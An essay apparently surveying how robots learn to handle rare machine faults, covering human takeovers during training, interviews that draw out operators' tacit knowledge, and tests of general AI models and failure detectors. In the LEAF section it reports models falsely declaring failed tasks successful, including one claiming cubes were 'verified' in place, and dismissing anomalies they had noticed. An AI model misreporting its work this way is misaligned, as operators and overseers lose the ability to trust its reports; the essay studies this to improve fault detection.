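The system labels actions above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all of them, with the label as part of its text input. In use, the input always contains the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that went well. The system always labels human corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues accept that people do not always choose the best action and that taking over can itself be disruptive. They regard corrections as useful mainly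 for fixing large mistakes.

In one of their tests, a two-armed robot assembled cardboard boxes that a factory uses to pack chocolates. It picked up a flat sheet, folded it into a box, stuck on a label and put the box in a crate. Training took two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could take over. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. The final policy succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at both folding and labelling within the ten-minute limit, and most failures came from running out of time. In the factory itself, the company filmed the robot assembling 59 boxes without interruption.

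Sometimes the flat sheets stuck together, and the robot had to put the extra ones back. Sticking is a problem with the material, so it is closer to a fault than a missed grasp is. This case suggests that practice on site can teach a robot to handle a frequent irregularity that it can fix with its own grippers.

Practice can also remove a known weakness without any takeovers. Amin and colleagues laid out T-shirts in a position that often led an earlier policy to fold them wrongly, with the collar off centre or facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded them correctly 97 per cent of the time. Someone had to know about the weakness, recreate it hundreds of times and judge the results.

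That judgment matters even more when there is a fault. Under RECAP's scoring, pausing to examine a suspicious bracket lowers the score. Loading it quickly earns a positive label unless the person scoring the episode notices that the bracket is wrong. A correct stop would also receive the penalty for failure unless the developers had defined it as a success.

### How well people intervene

Physical Intelligence acknowledges that the quality of a correction depends on the person's timing and skill. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Q-OIL*. Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and an estimate, $V^*$, of how close each situation was to success.

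The participants did not seem to react to single bad actions, because the robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. They tended to step in when progress had stalled or reversed. The researchers describe this with a simple rule, in which a takeover becomes more likely when

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta$$

so that the situation $s_t$ is hardly better than the one $k$ steps earlier. On data they had set aside, this rule caught 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the latest action. Most of its alarms were still false, since only 17.5 per cent matched an intervention, though random guessing managed 8 per cent. People evidently respond to other cues as well.

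People's corrections were often mediocre. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and 30.1 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. On average, finishing the task after a person's action took 3.16 times as long as after the best available action during takeovers, compared with 1.91 times as long during ordinary demonstrations. This suggests that rescuing a robot is harder than doing the task from the start.

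These figures may understate the participants' skill, because they worked from two camera views with a device that could move the gripper but not rotate it. Some of the lost progress may reflect useful retreats of the kind RaC encourages, or a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats takeovers as suggestions. The robot learns by trial and error and gets a small bonus for the person's actions, so it tries similar ones and keeps those that work. The system stops the bonus from spreading to the moments before the takeover, because otherwise the robot would learn that getting into trouble is valuable. In a test, a two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack pocket in half of 30 attempts. A method that combined trial and error with copying the takeovers, but gave no bonus, never succeeded.

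Takeovers are harder still on humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), a study led by XPENG Robotics, operators controlled a humanoid's body and hands through motion capture. When a supervisor saw a failure coming, the robot paused while the operator copied its pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating, pulling the hand back or adjusting to the robot's position.

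A policy that copied these takeovers as HG-DAgger does, treating everything the person did as correct, also became hesitant. It did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone on both tasks, putting bread in a toaster and wiping a whiteboard.

ROVE instead uses a value function to select the better actions, and it marks recovery as beginning when the operator's adjustment period ends. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0 to 80.0 per cent on the whiteboard task, in 20 trials, and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task, in 30. Marking recovery from the start of the takeover, with the setup otherwise unchanged, lowered success on the whiteboard task from 65 to 50 per cent. Twenty trials are too few to establish the size of that effect, but a drop is consistent with the poor result from copying everything.

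### Faults that takeovers miss

Even if people steer well, takeovers will yield few examples of faults. The number to expect from a supervised run is roughly

$$E=\lambda\,N\,p_{\text{notice}}\,p_{\text{fix}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance of a given fault in one cycle, $N$ is the number of supervised cycles, $p_{\text{notice}}$ is the chance that the supervisor notices the fault, and $p_{\text{fix}}$ is the chance that the supervisor can then fix it by steering the robot. Take the earlier example of a fault that strikes once in 2,000 one-minute cycles, and suppose both chances are one half. Forty hours of supervision would then yield only as many examples on average as ten hours of ordinary recording.

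The chance that a person notices the problem could be well below one half. If people step in mainly when progress stalls, they have little reason to step in when a robot loads the wrong brackets at its normal pace. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test machine faults. An experienced operator standing next to the feeder might well hear that something was wrong, but a supervisor watching through cameras without sound could not.

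An unnoticed fault can also add a bad example to the training data, which is worse than leaving a gap. RaC's training set includes episodes that the robot completes without help. If the robot presses a wrong bracket and nobody notices, the episode looks like a success, and the next policy trains on it.

A supervisor can't fix some faults through the robot. To clear the wedged bracket, someone may have to stop the machine, walk over and lift the lid by hand. The robot's log would then record the stop but not the repair. It could still teach a robot when to call for help, because the moments before the stop show what the fault looked like. But developers would have to save those moments and label the stop as correct, and current systems often do the opposite.

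*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that retrains a policy while the robot is working, with a new version after every five saved episodes. On four tasks, including inserting a screwdriver bit, it improved the policy more than the same amount of extra demonstrations did, in sessions of under an hour. The system saves only episodes that the operator confirms as successful. It discards those that failed, timed out or ended in a stop, even when stopping was correct.

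Editing the recordings can also remove the operator's diagnosis. ROVE's developers cut the pause between the robot's last action and the start of the takeover. This loses nothing when the robot has missed a slice of bread, but at a faulty machine the operator may use that pause to listen, look around and decide what is wrong.

Finally, a person can take over during a fault only if it occurs, and a rare fault may never occur during training. RECAP's two rounds of box assembly came to 1,920 attempts. A fault that occurs on average once in 2,000 attempts would have a 38 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. A hundred robots working in parallel on one-minute cycles would encounter such a fault about every 20 minutes, but one person cannot watch a hundred robots closely, so more of those faults would go unnoticed.

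## What experienced operators know that recordings miss

A fault that occurs once in 2,000 one-minute cycles will probably be missing from ten hours of footage, but an operator who works 1,700 hours a year deals with it about 50 times. A manufacturer can therefore learn about many faults by asking the people who have fixed them, but those people can put only part of what they know into words.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

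Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described this difficulty in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that people recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot explain how. Writers on factories now use his term, tacit knowledge, for nearly everything a skilled worker knows that nobody has written down. Used this way, the term covers three different cases, and each needs its own method.

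In the simplest case, the operator could state what she knows, but nobody has asked. She may know, for example, that one supplier's brackets jam more often. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Tacit Knowledge Elicitation for Shop-floor Workers with an Intelligent Assistant*, call this expressible tacit knowledge, which includes rules of thumb and tricks of the trade. An interview is the obvious way to collect it.

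Other knowledge is easier to show than to state, such as how to twist a wedged bracket so that it comes free without bending. Demonstrations suit this kind of skill, but being good at a job doesn't make someone good at demonstrating it to a robot. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) reports simulations in which every demonstration completed the task, yet differences in path, contact angle or timing lowered the robot's success by 70 percentage points on average. The paper also reports a study with 20 novices that used augmented-reality guidance to train people to demonstrate better. Two months later, robots that learned from the trained participants still did better on new tasks, by 24 points at avoiding obstacles and by an average of 39 at handling unfamiliar fruits. Experienced operators may need similar training before anyone records them.

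Years of exposure also train perception. The operator hears a roughness in the feeder that a visitor would miss, though she may be unable to say what is different about it. Neither her description nor a video of her hands would teach someone else to hear it. But she can tell whether a sound is wrong, so she could sort a few hundred short audio clips into normal and rough, and software could learn the distinction from her labels. Before using her labels, the manufacturer can test her on clips whose outcome it knows. If half of 20 clips come from just before a jam, someone guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

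### Reconstructing a real incident

An operator who is asked how she deals with jams may simply recite the official procedure. The critical decision method avoids this by asking about one event that really happened. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, present it as an extension of an older technique for studying critical incidents, with added questions about cues and about what made a situation seem typical. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, explain how to carry it out:

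1. Choose a real incident, preferably from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. Incidents that include mistakes are useful too.
2. Let the person tell the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Build a timeline of what happened, what the person noticed and what they did. A sketch of the scene usually helps.
4. Find the decision points, meaning the moments when the person could have acted differently, even if only a novice would have done so.
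5. Probe each decision point by asking about cues, options, similar past incidents, information the person wanted but lacked, and "what if" variations.

Suppose an interviewer asks the feeder operator about her jam. She first says that she heard a rough noise, stopped the machine, removed a wrong bracket and checked the last twelve pressed parts. When they go through the timeline, she adds that she had opened a new box of brackets twelve minutes earlier. When the interviewer asks what she noticed first, she remembers that two brackets had arrived crooked before the noise began.

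The interviewer then asks what she would have done if she had opened the box an hour earlier. She says she would have checked all sixty parts pressed since then, so her rule is to check every part made from the new box. The video shows her checking twelve parts, and a policy that copied the video might check twelve every time.

Klein and MacGregor found a question of this type especially useful with wildland firefighters. They asked what would have happened if the firefighters had not taken some action, and the answers revealed what the firefighters had been expecting.

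The method puts more weight on cues than on lists of pros and cons because of how experienced people decide. Klein and MacGregor argue that fire commanders mostly recognise a situation as typical, and so know their goals, the warning signs to watch for and the obvious response. They consider another option only if the obvious one won't work. One commander, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, rejected a harness and then another standard piece of equipment before settling on a ladder belt, without ever comparing all three. If an interviewer asked him to rank the alternatives, he might describe a comparison he never made.

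The interview method works least well when people recognise a situation fastest. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that the cues behind such decisions were particularly hard to obtain, because people are less conscious of them. Their interviews with paramedics still produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims, including some that appear before the standard symptoms. The list became the basis for a training video.

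Choosing whom to interview also takes thought, because length of service and rank are imperfect guides to skill, and the best operators may be too busy to take part or uncomfortable talking at length.

Applied cognitive task analysis does not depend on a remembered incident, so it is useful when nobody has seen a fault recently. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of software engineers, used its three parts: a task diagram, a knowledge audit and a simulation. The diagram divides a job into steps and marks those that need judgment. In the audit, the person gives examples of expertise, such as spotting something abnormal, and in the simulation they work through a scenario. However, an operator may respond differently to an imagined jam than to a real one, with a supervisor waiting and parts piling up.

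A third approach is to have people think aloud as they work. In *Verbal protocol accuracy in fault diagnosis*, Brinkman (1993) compared people who diagnosed faults while thinking aloud, people who reported their thinking afterwards and people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made diagnosis considerably slower but did not change its accuracy or the strategy people used. It also gave more valid information about strategy than reporting afterwards.

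That result counts against the critical decision method, which relies on memory. If a manufacturer can stage a fault safely, it should probably have an operator think aloud while dealing with it. The critical decision method is better for faults that are dangerous or expensive to reproduce, or too rare to occur during a researcher's visit. Kernan Freire and colleagues describe a compromise in which a worker comments on a recording of a colleague's work. This would suit factories that already have head-camera footage, because it doesn't slow anyone down.

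### How much experts leave out

Studies of surgeons have measured how much experts omit when they describe their work. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons to explain how to insert a temporary shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, and five with instruments and visual aids in front of them. The tenth had a structured interview using cognitive task analysis, the family of methods that includes those above.

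The surgeons who gave descriptions without a structured interview left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The description from the interview was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than theirs, but only one surgeon was interviewed, so some of that advantage may have come from the surgeon rather than the method.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the front of the neck, and also interviewed them. Three other surgeons helped produce a standard list of 46 steps. When teaching, the experts omitted on average 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions on the list. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

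In the structured interviews that followed, the experts mentioned 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting, so even then they still left out about a third.

Interviewing more people should help. If each operator mentions a share $p$ of the relevant steps, and what one leaves out is independent of what the others leave out, then $n$ operators together mention

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

of them. With $p$ at two thirds, three operators would cover 96 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because the steps that have become automatic for one operator are likely to have become automatic for the others.

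These omission rates don't transfer directly to factories. Both studies had few participants and covered one procedure each, and the 2014 figure for decisions is based on a list of only five. The researchers' explanation is that steps become automatic with practice, so people leave them out of their descriptions. That seems to apply more generally, and someone who loads brackets all day gets plenty of practice.

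For robots, omitted decisions also matter more than omitted actions, because a camera can record an action the operator forgets to mention, such as lifting the lid, but not a decision. A newly discovered fault has no standard list of steps to check her account against, so a manufacturer may have no way of knowing how much is missing.

Direct evidence from industry shows that operators' visible behaviour and written records leave out part of their work. Schaafstal and Schraagen (1992), in *A method for cognitive task analysis*, observed that automation was making process operators' work harder to see, because they mainly handle information from screens, colleagues and memory. Traditional methods that list physical actions therefore describe these jobs poorly.

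They also pointed out that diagnosis follows much the same course in circuits, cars, power plants and medicine. People interpret the symptoms, think of possible causes, test them and then apply a remedy. Knowing these steps helps an interviewer spot gaps. If an operator's account jumps from the noise to the wrong bracket, the interviewer can ask what else might have caused the noise and how she ruled it out.

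Maintenance records seldom fill these gaps. According to *Plant Memory* (2026), a typical system lists the parts used in a repair and their cost, but rarely why the equipment failed or what fixed it. Where that information exists, it may be in a 40-character note or a mixed-language remark, such as one in Hindi and English saying there was no grease and the bearing had jammed. Kernan Freire and colleagues counted over 100 problems while observing three shifts in detergent production, where workers summarise an entire shift in one text box.

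### Can people explain their own choices?

People also give wrong explanations. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot directly observe the causes of their choices and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. An operator might likewise say that she stopped because of a noise when she was actually responding to a vibration in the bench.

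K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can report thoughts they are having or have just had. They go wrong when asked to explain why they did something or to generalise over many occasions, because they have to infer the answer. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) cite Ericsson and Simon's work for the finding that thinking aloud slows people down, since speaking takes longer than thinking. Consistent with this, people in Brinkman's experiment who spoke while diagnosing worked more slowly but in the same way.

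The reply supports thinking aloud more strongly than it supports interviews held weeks later. An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking what the operator saw, heard and did next before asking for her reasons. The team can then treat those reasons as hypotheses. To test whether the noise matters, for instance, they could play a recording of it near a healthy machine and see whether she reaches for the stop button.

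An operator's mistaken explanation of how they noticed a fault does less harm in robotics than it would in psychology. The robot needs a cue that predicts the fault, but it doesn't have to be the one the operator used. If rough noise reliably precedes jams, a robot can use it even if the operator was responding to vibration.

Operators may also not want to share what they know. In *Unlocking Tacit Knowledge in Industrial Production*, Finkel and Wurster asked 23 managers from 14 German companies what made it hard to preserve production workers' knowledge. Of 71 answers, 30 concerned social factors such as motivation and fear of losing relevance. "People keep their knowledge to stay indispensable," one manager said. These are managers' opinions of their workers, but the motive is easy to understand, especially if the knowledge will train a robot to do the same job.

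Interview conditions can make this knowledge even harder to collect. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) notes that factories may limit researchers' time with operators or require a manager to be present. An operator may not want to admit in front of her manager that she routinely ignores an alarm, even though that would be useful for researchers to know.

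### Turning an interview into something a robot team can use

A behaviour-cloning policy cannot learn directly from an interview transcript, so the robot team has to turn the operator's account into something usable. The feeder interview could supply five such things.

The first thing to write is a list of faults and cues, with the earliest signs of each fault and whatever distinguishes it from similar problems. The operator might explain that a wrong bracket makes an intermittent rough noise, usually soon after someone opens a new box, and that crooked brackets tend to follow. A dry track, by contrast, squeals steadily, and the parts it delivers are fine.

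The team can use this list to draft a stopping rule precise enough for a computer to check. The robot might stop when rough noise lasts three seconds or when two of the last twenty brackets arrive crooked. It would then hold back everything pressed since the last box was opened and call someone. Operators rarely think in exact thresholds, so the team would have to set these numbers from data and ask the operator whether the results look sensible.

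The rule is useful even with many false alarms. If only one rough noise in ten came from a wrong bracket that would spoil a batch, stopping every time would still be well worth it at the costs assumed earlier for a stop and a bad batch.

In the interview, the operator can also label existing recordings by watching her own footage and marking when she first noticed a problem, what she suspected and whether stopping was right. Her labels would identify a jam that is otherwise hidden in an episode called "load the brackets".

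Some policies can already use labels like these. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes a method that adds short texts to segments of robot recordings about, for example, the objects in view, the segment's purpose and how it depends on the segments around it. When the robot runs, it receives newly generated text of the same kind along with its instruction. The software writes these texts from video frames and information about the task, so it would miss a noise that wasn't recorded, but an operator could add it to the text.

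An operator's words may need rephrasing before a robot can use them. *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) points out that the language in robot training data is much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech. A policy may be unable to act on "it sounds off", whereas "move the bracket from the track to the reject bin" resembles its training instructions because it names an action, an object and a destination.

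If an interview shows that the operator relies on something the robot cannot sense, the team knows which sensor to add. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) explains that when operators act on cues the policy does not receive, demonstrations that are consistent to them can appear inconsistent in the policy's data. In silent footage, the feeder operator seems to lift the lid at random. A microphone on the feeder would supply the missing sound, and a barcode scan whenever someone opens a box would let the robot determine how many parts to hold back. Without the interview, the team might have thought of the microphone but probably not the scan.

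Engineers could also turn the incident into a test by hiding a few wrong brackets in a box and letting the robot press 35 parts from it before one reaches the track. The robot passes if it stops, holds back all 35 and calls for help. If it holds back twelve, it has copied the number in the video. A second test with a dry track would show whether it also holds back good parts.

### Language models and spoken demonstrations

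Interviews like these take hours of a skilled analyst's time, so several groups are trying to automate them. Kernan Freire and colleagues built an assistant that starts a conversation when a worker finishes a batch. It displays production data, asks how the worker contributed to the result and then asks about particular moments. If the worker names none, the assistant picks periods when production went unusually well or badly. The data should help workers remember what happened, but Ericsson and Simon considered people's answers about why they did something the least reliable kind.

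Plant Memory starts with maintenance records. It generates questions for technicians about missing information and queues entries for people to check, with the lowest-confidence entries first. General AI agents can search the verified records but can only propose changes to them.

Current language models can follow an interview guide. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT instructed to ask one question at a time, request concrete examples when answers are vague and use the participant's preferred language. The interviews were about software teams, but the same instructions would suit a factory where operators speak several languages. Operators may not talk freely to such a system, however, and *Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Elicitation in Industry 5.0*, a literature review, treats operator acceptance as a key challenge.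 No published study appears to have shown that robots handle faults better after AI-led interviews with operators.

A language model could also infer what experts know from what they do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in maths tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 320 conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, with replies from a novice tutor and an expert. The model wrote a guide to how experts respond, which the researchers compared with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

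Next, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths replied to pupils' mistakes. Without a guide, they scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews, and it disappeared with the model's guide.

The title claims more than this result can support about faults. The advantage over the interview-based guide came mainly from kinder replies, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also scored the replies in the main analysis, although the researchers repeated their work with other models. A bigger problem with applying this to factories is that the tutoring conversations included the pupil's mistake in writing, so the model had access to what the expert was responding to. Silent footage of the feeder does not contain the noise, so even a better language model could only guess at it.

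Recording operators' explanations as they demonstrate would help, because they could mention a sound or smell that the sensors miss. FARMAR, a European project on farm robots, plans to have farmers both show and explain their routines, according to CORDIS's *AI-powered robots learn from farmers for resilient agriculture*, its entry in the EU research database. The project plans to turn short demonstrations, observations and spoken notes into step-by-step instructions for small ground vehicles and drones. Farmers will be able to review and adjust the instructions in an app. The project also intends to produce legal guidance on consent, ownership and sharing the value of models trained on farms, which may make people more willing to contribute what they know.

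*AI-Powered Robots Learn Real-World Tasks From Human Experts* (Moore, 2026) reports that FARMAR has €1.79 million in funding and that an engineering company known for its nuclear decommissioning robots will build the prototypes. Moore suggests that the approach might later apply to manufacturing. These are still plans, since the project started in October 2026 and runs until September 2030, according to Tampere University's *Emerging Technologies Lab Secures Competitive EU funding for FARMAR Project*. The project's description also concentrates on farmers' routines. If farmers explain only their routines, the spoken notes will leave out rare failures for the same reason that ordinary recordings do.

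## Whether general AI models and failure detectors can fill the gap

A robot might not need to learn about faults from workers. General AI models are trained on large amounts of text, probably including repair manuals and engineers' accounts of breakdowns, so a model may provide more information about jammed feeders than any single operator could. A robot with no training on faults could also still be useful if a detector stopped it in time and a person took over. These two possibilities form the strongest reply to the argument from missing data, and experiments from 2026 test several parts of that reply.

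### General models in control of a robot

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models that control a robot notice and fix their own failures. They built 40 simulated tabletop tasks in which the obvious approach fails, even when repeated, for a reason the model isn't told. For example, a key turns only one way, or a card lies too flat for the gripper to pinch.

Some of the hidden causes in these tasks resemble faults, though none of the tasks includes an industrial machine. In three tasks, the arm's movements are always slightly off, as on a badly calibrated robot. In others, a shelf bracket is loose or a table has one short leg.

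Each task comes in three versions, which makes 120 instances per model. The model receives two camera views and the robot's position, and it can move the gripper and write programs to analyse the images. An attempt ends when the model declares that it has finished or uses up its budget, and the model is told whether it succeeded only after that. It gets up to three attempts and keeps its record of the earlier ones. The simulator restores the original scene before each retry in 34 tasks, but in the other six the model has to continue from the scene as the previous attempt left it.

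| Model | Success on first attempt (%) | Success within three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.5 | 20.0 |

The best of these models recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made and repaired an error in 87 per cent of its first-attempt successes. The gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Sol suggests that scores are rising quickly. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned four robot policies on successful runs of the tasks, and none succeeded at the first attempt on more than 16.1 per cent of 31 new instances.

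In a factory, success on the first attempt matters more than success within three attempts, because a production line can't be reset to undo a mistake such as pressing the wrong bracket.

First-attempt success depended heavily on the type of hidden cause. When the arm was badly calibrated, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 89 per cent of instances and Opus 5.5 on 100 per cent. Both succeeded on only 20 per cent when an object's shape was misleading and 33 per cent when the cause was physical, such as uneven weight.

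These two models struggled mainly with diagnosis. The researchers took failed first attempts from eight of the hardest tasks and gave a fresh copy of the same model one more try, with varying amounts of information. When told only that the earlier attempt had failed, Opus 5.5 succeeded 43 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29 per cent. When the models were told the hidden cause but not what to do about it, the rates rose to 93 and 71 per cent. The effect is large, though there were only 14 or 15 failed attempts per model, each retried twice.

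In one task, a robot has to put blue cubes into a box with a nearly invisible lid. When Opus 5.5 lowered a cube, the arm stopped about two centimetres too high. The model treated this as the cube reaching the floor of the box, let go, and reported the cubes as "all resting flat and verified". Four models made 36 attempts in total, and none removed the lid. With information about the lid, Opus 5.5 probed for it with a closed gripper, swept it aside and put the cubes in.

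This is worrying for fault detection because the model had the evidence and dismissed it. On this task and one other where failures were hard to see, the models reported success in 85 per cent of failed attempts. In 69 per cent of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model had recorded something odd but dismissed it. A model controlling the press might likewise attribute a rough noise to ordinary wear.

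The models also rarely went back to finished work. In tasks with several steps, a later movement often undid an earlier step, for instance by knocking a block off its mark. The models restored everything in at most a third of those attempts. Checking the last dozen pressed parts also requires going back to finished work.

Better instructions help with some of this. Xie and colleagues wrote five rules, including to test an assumption before doing anything irreversible and never to explain away an anomaly. With these rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75.0 to 90.0 per cent, but its first-attempt success rate rose only from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent.

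### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

In LEAF, a leading model could usually carry out the repair once it had the cause of the failure. These simulated repairs required fairly simple movements, such as sliding a lid off a box. In a physically harder test, Kshitiz and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, control a real two-armed robot as it took apart a LEGO structure and sorted the bricks.

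At each step the model received three camera images, the position of both grippers, the current instruction and pictures of a person doing the same step. It then chose one small movement. It had no tools and could not run code.

The model completed only one of nine runs, though its approach was sensible. It held the structure with one arm, pulled a brick with the other, checked the wrist camera and tried again after a miss. When the control software rejected a movement that would have brought the grippers too close together, it moved one arm out of the way. But the gripper repeatedly closed beside a brick or just short of it. When each gripper did hold a brick, the model often rocked or twisted the bricks instead of pulling them straight apart.

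The successful run took 88 minutes, including 81 minutes of waiting for the model's answers. A faster model would remove most of that delay, but it would still need to line the gripper up with the brick. The policy trained on β-Data, in which a second person keeps disturbing the demonstrator, took apart a single structure in 19 of 20 trials.

The general model could reason about the task but lacked what Rasmussen calls skill-based behaviour, while a policy trained by behaviour cloning tends to have the skill but not the reasoning. For example, a general model might work out that a wrong bracket is wedged in the feeder track but be unable to twist it free.

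This gap matters less for faults, though, than the LEGO result suggests. Stopping the press, holding back the last dozen parts and calling a mechanic take knowledge but hardly any dexterity. A general model that diagnosed faults reliably would therefore be valuable even if it never touched the feeder, so the weakness of general models at diagnosis in LEAF is the more serious problem.

### Combining a general model with trained movements

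Developers can also let a general model do the diagnosis and a trained policy do the moving. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, built a system that works like this:

1. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, reconstructs the robot's workstation in simulation from camera images and recorded movements.
2. The agent attempts the task there. When an attempt fails, it diagnoses the failure, names a remedy such as "push the stuck ring down" and develops a way to carry it out.
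3. Successful attempts train a policy for the task, and recoveries train a separate recovery policy.
4. On the real robot, a general model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) compares recent camera images with the starting scene every ten seconds. If it finds a problem that the recovery policy has learned to fix, that policy gets 50 seconds to try, and the model then checks the result.
5. If the robot has no suitable recovery, or the recovery fails, a person steers the robot through it. The recording becomes training data.

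The researchers tested the system on four real tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile, and discarding one. With 20 trials per task, the original task policy had an average success rate of 23.8 per cent. Further training on the robot's own successes and on people's demonstrations raised the rate to 77.5 per cent, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 per cent.

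Most of the improvement therefore came from practice and human demonstrations rather than from the recovery skills. Those skills raised the number of successes in 80 trials from 62 to 70. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in ten by chance, although success rose on all four tasks. People also contributed to this gain, because their demonstrations helped train the recovery policy.

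On the tile-drawing task, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. That is encouraging, but with only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as about one in three.

The robot learned to stand up a fallen tile, reinsert a pencil and remove a ring stacked in the wrong order. These are problems with objects on the table, and most are slips. The system could miss a machine fault in two ways. The monitor uses the starting images as its example of a proper scene, so wrong brackets already in the feeder would look normal. The agent can discover a jam in simulation only if the simulated parts include the misshapen bracket that causes it.

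### How failure detectors work

Detecting a failure is easier, because the detector only has to determine that something is wrong. It updates a score as the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score may measure how unfamiliar the situation is, how closely it resembles past failures, or how long the attempt has taken.

Unfamiliarity scores need no examples of failure, which makes them attractive for rare faults. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several. In one of them, random network distillation, engineers start with a neural network $f$ whose settings are random and fixed. They then train a second network, $\hat f$, to reproduce its output on observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ from successful runs. The score at moment $t$ is the second network's error:

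$$s_t=\lVert f(o_t,a_t)-\hat f(o_t,a_t)\rVert^{2}$$

The second network has practised only on familiar situations, so its error tends to grow in unfamiliar ones.

But an unfamiliar situation isn't always a failure. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a robot trained with white and grey towels sometimes managed to clean up a spill with a green one, and an alarm during those successful runs would have been false. *RAFAIL* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a detector misses a subtle but important mistake in how the robot handles an object. A detector that looks for unfamiliar situations could also miss a bracket that is two millimetres too long, because it may look familiar.

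*SAFE* (2025) trains a classifier on the internal activity of a vision-language-action model during both successful and failed runs. On tasks missing from its training, the best version gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, if the robot's policy doesn't distinguish a wrong bracket from a right one, its internal activity may contain nothing for the classifier to detect.

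Both methods can set their threshold with a technique called conformal prediction. Engineers compute the score on a set of successful runs and find its average $\mu_t$ at each moment. They then add a margin $h_t$, large enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. The alarm sounds when

$$s_t>\mu_t+h_t$$

If $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, up to one good run in twenty sets off a false alarm. With one-minute cycles that could mean 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Engineers can choose a smaller $\alpha$, but this raises the threshold and lets more failures through. The method gives no guarantee about missed failures.

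A detector can also reduce false alarms by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several images in a row, as in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). This prevents one noisy image from halting the robot but slightly delays the alarm.

The limit on false alarms holds only while conditions resemble those in the successful runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a real robot with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. With one policy, the SAFE detector averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Training and calibrating the detector on altered scenes and instructions raised this to 0.54. But more than half of the test episodes were failures, so a detector that called every episode a failure would have scored 0.73. With a second policy, the improved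 detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for calling every episode a failure.

In a survey of work up to April 2026, Kim and colleagues consider interventions triggered by a robot's uncertainty an immature part of robot safety.

A time limit is the simplest failure detector, and it does surprisingly well. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared an existing detector, FIPER, with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm when a run has lasted too long. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that did not. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712.

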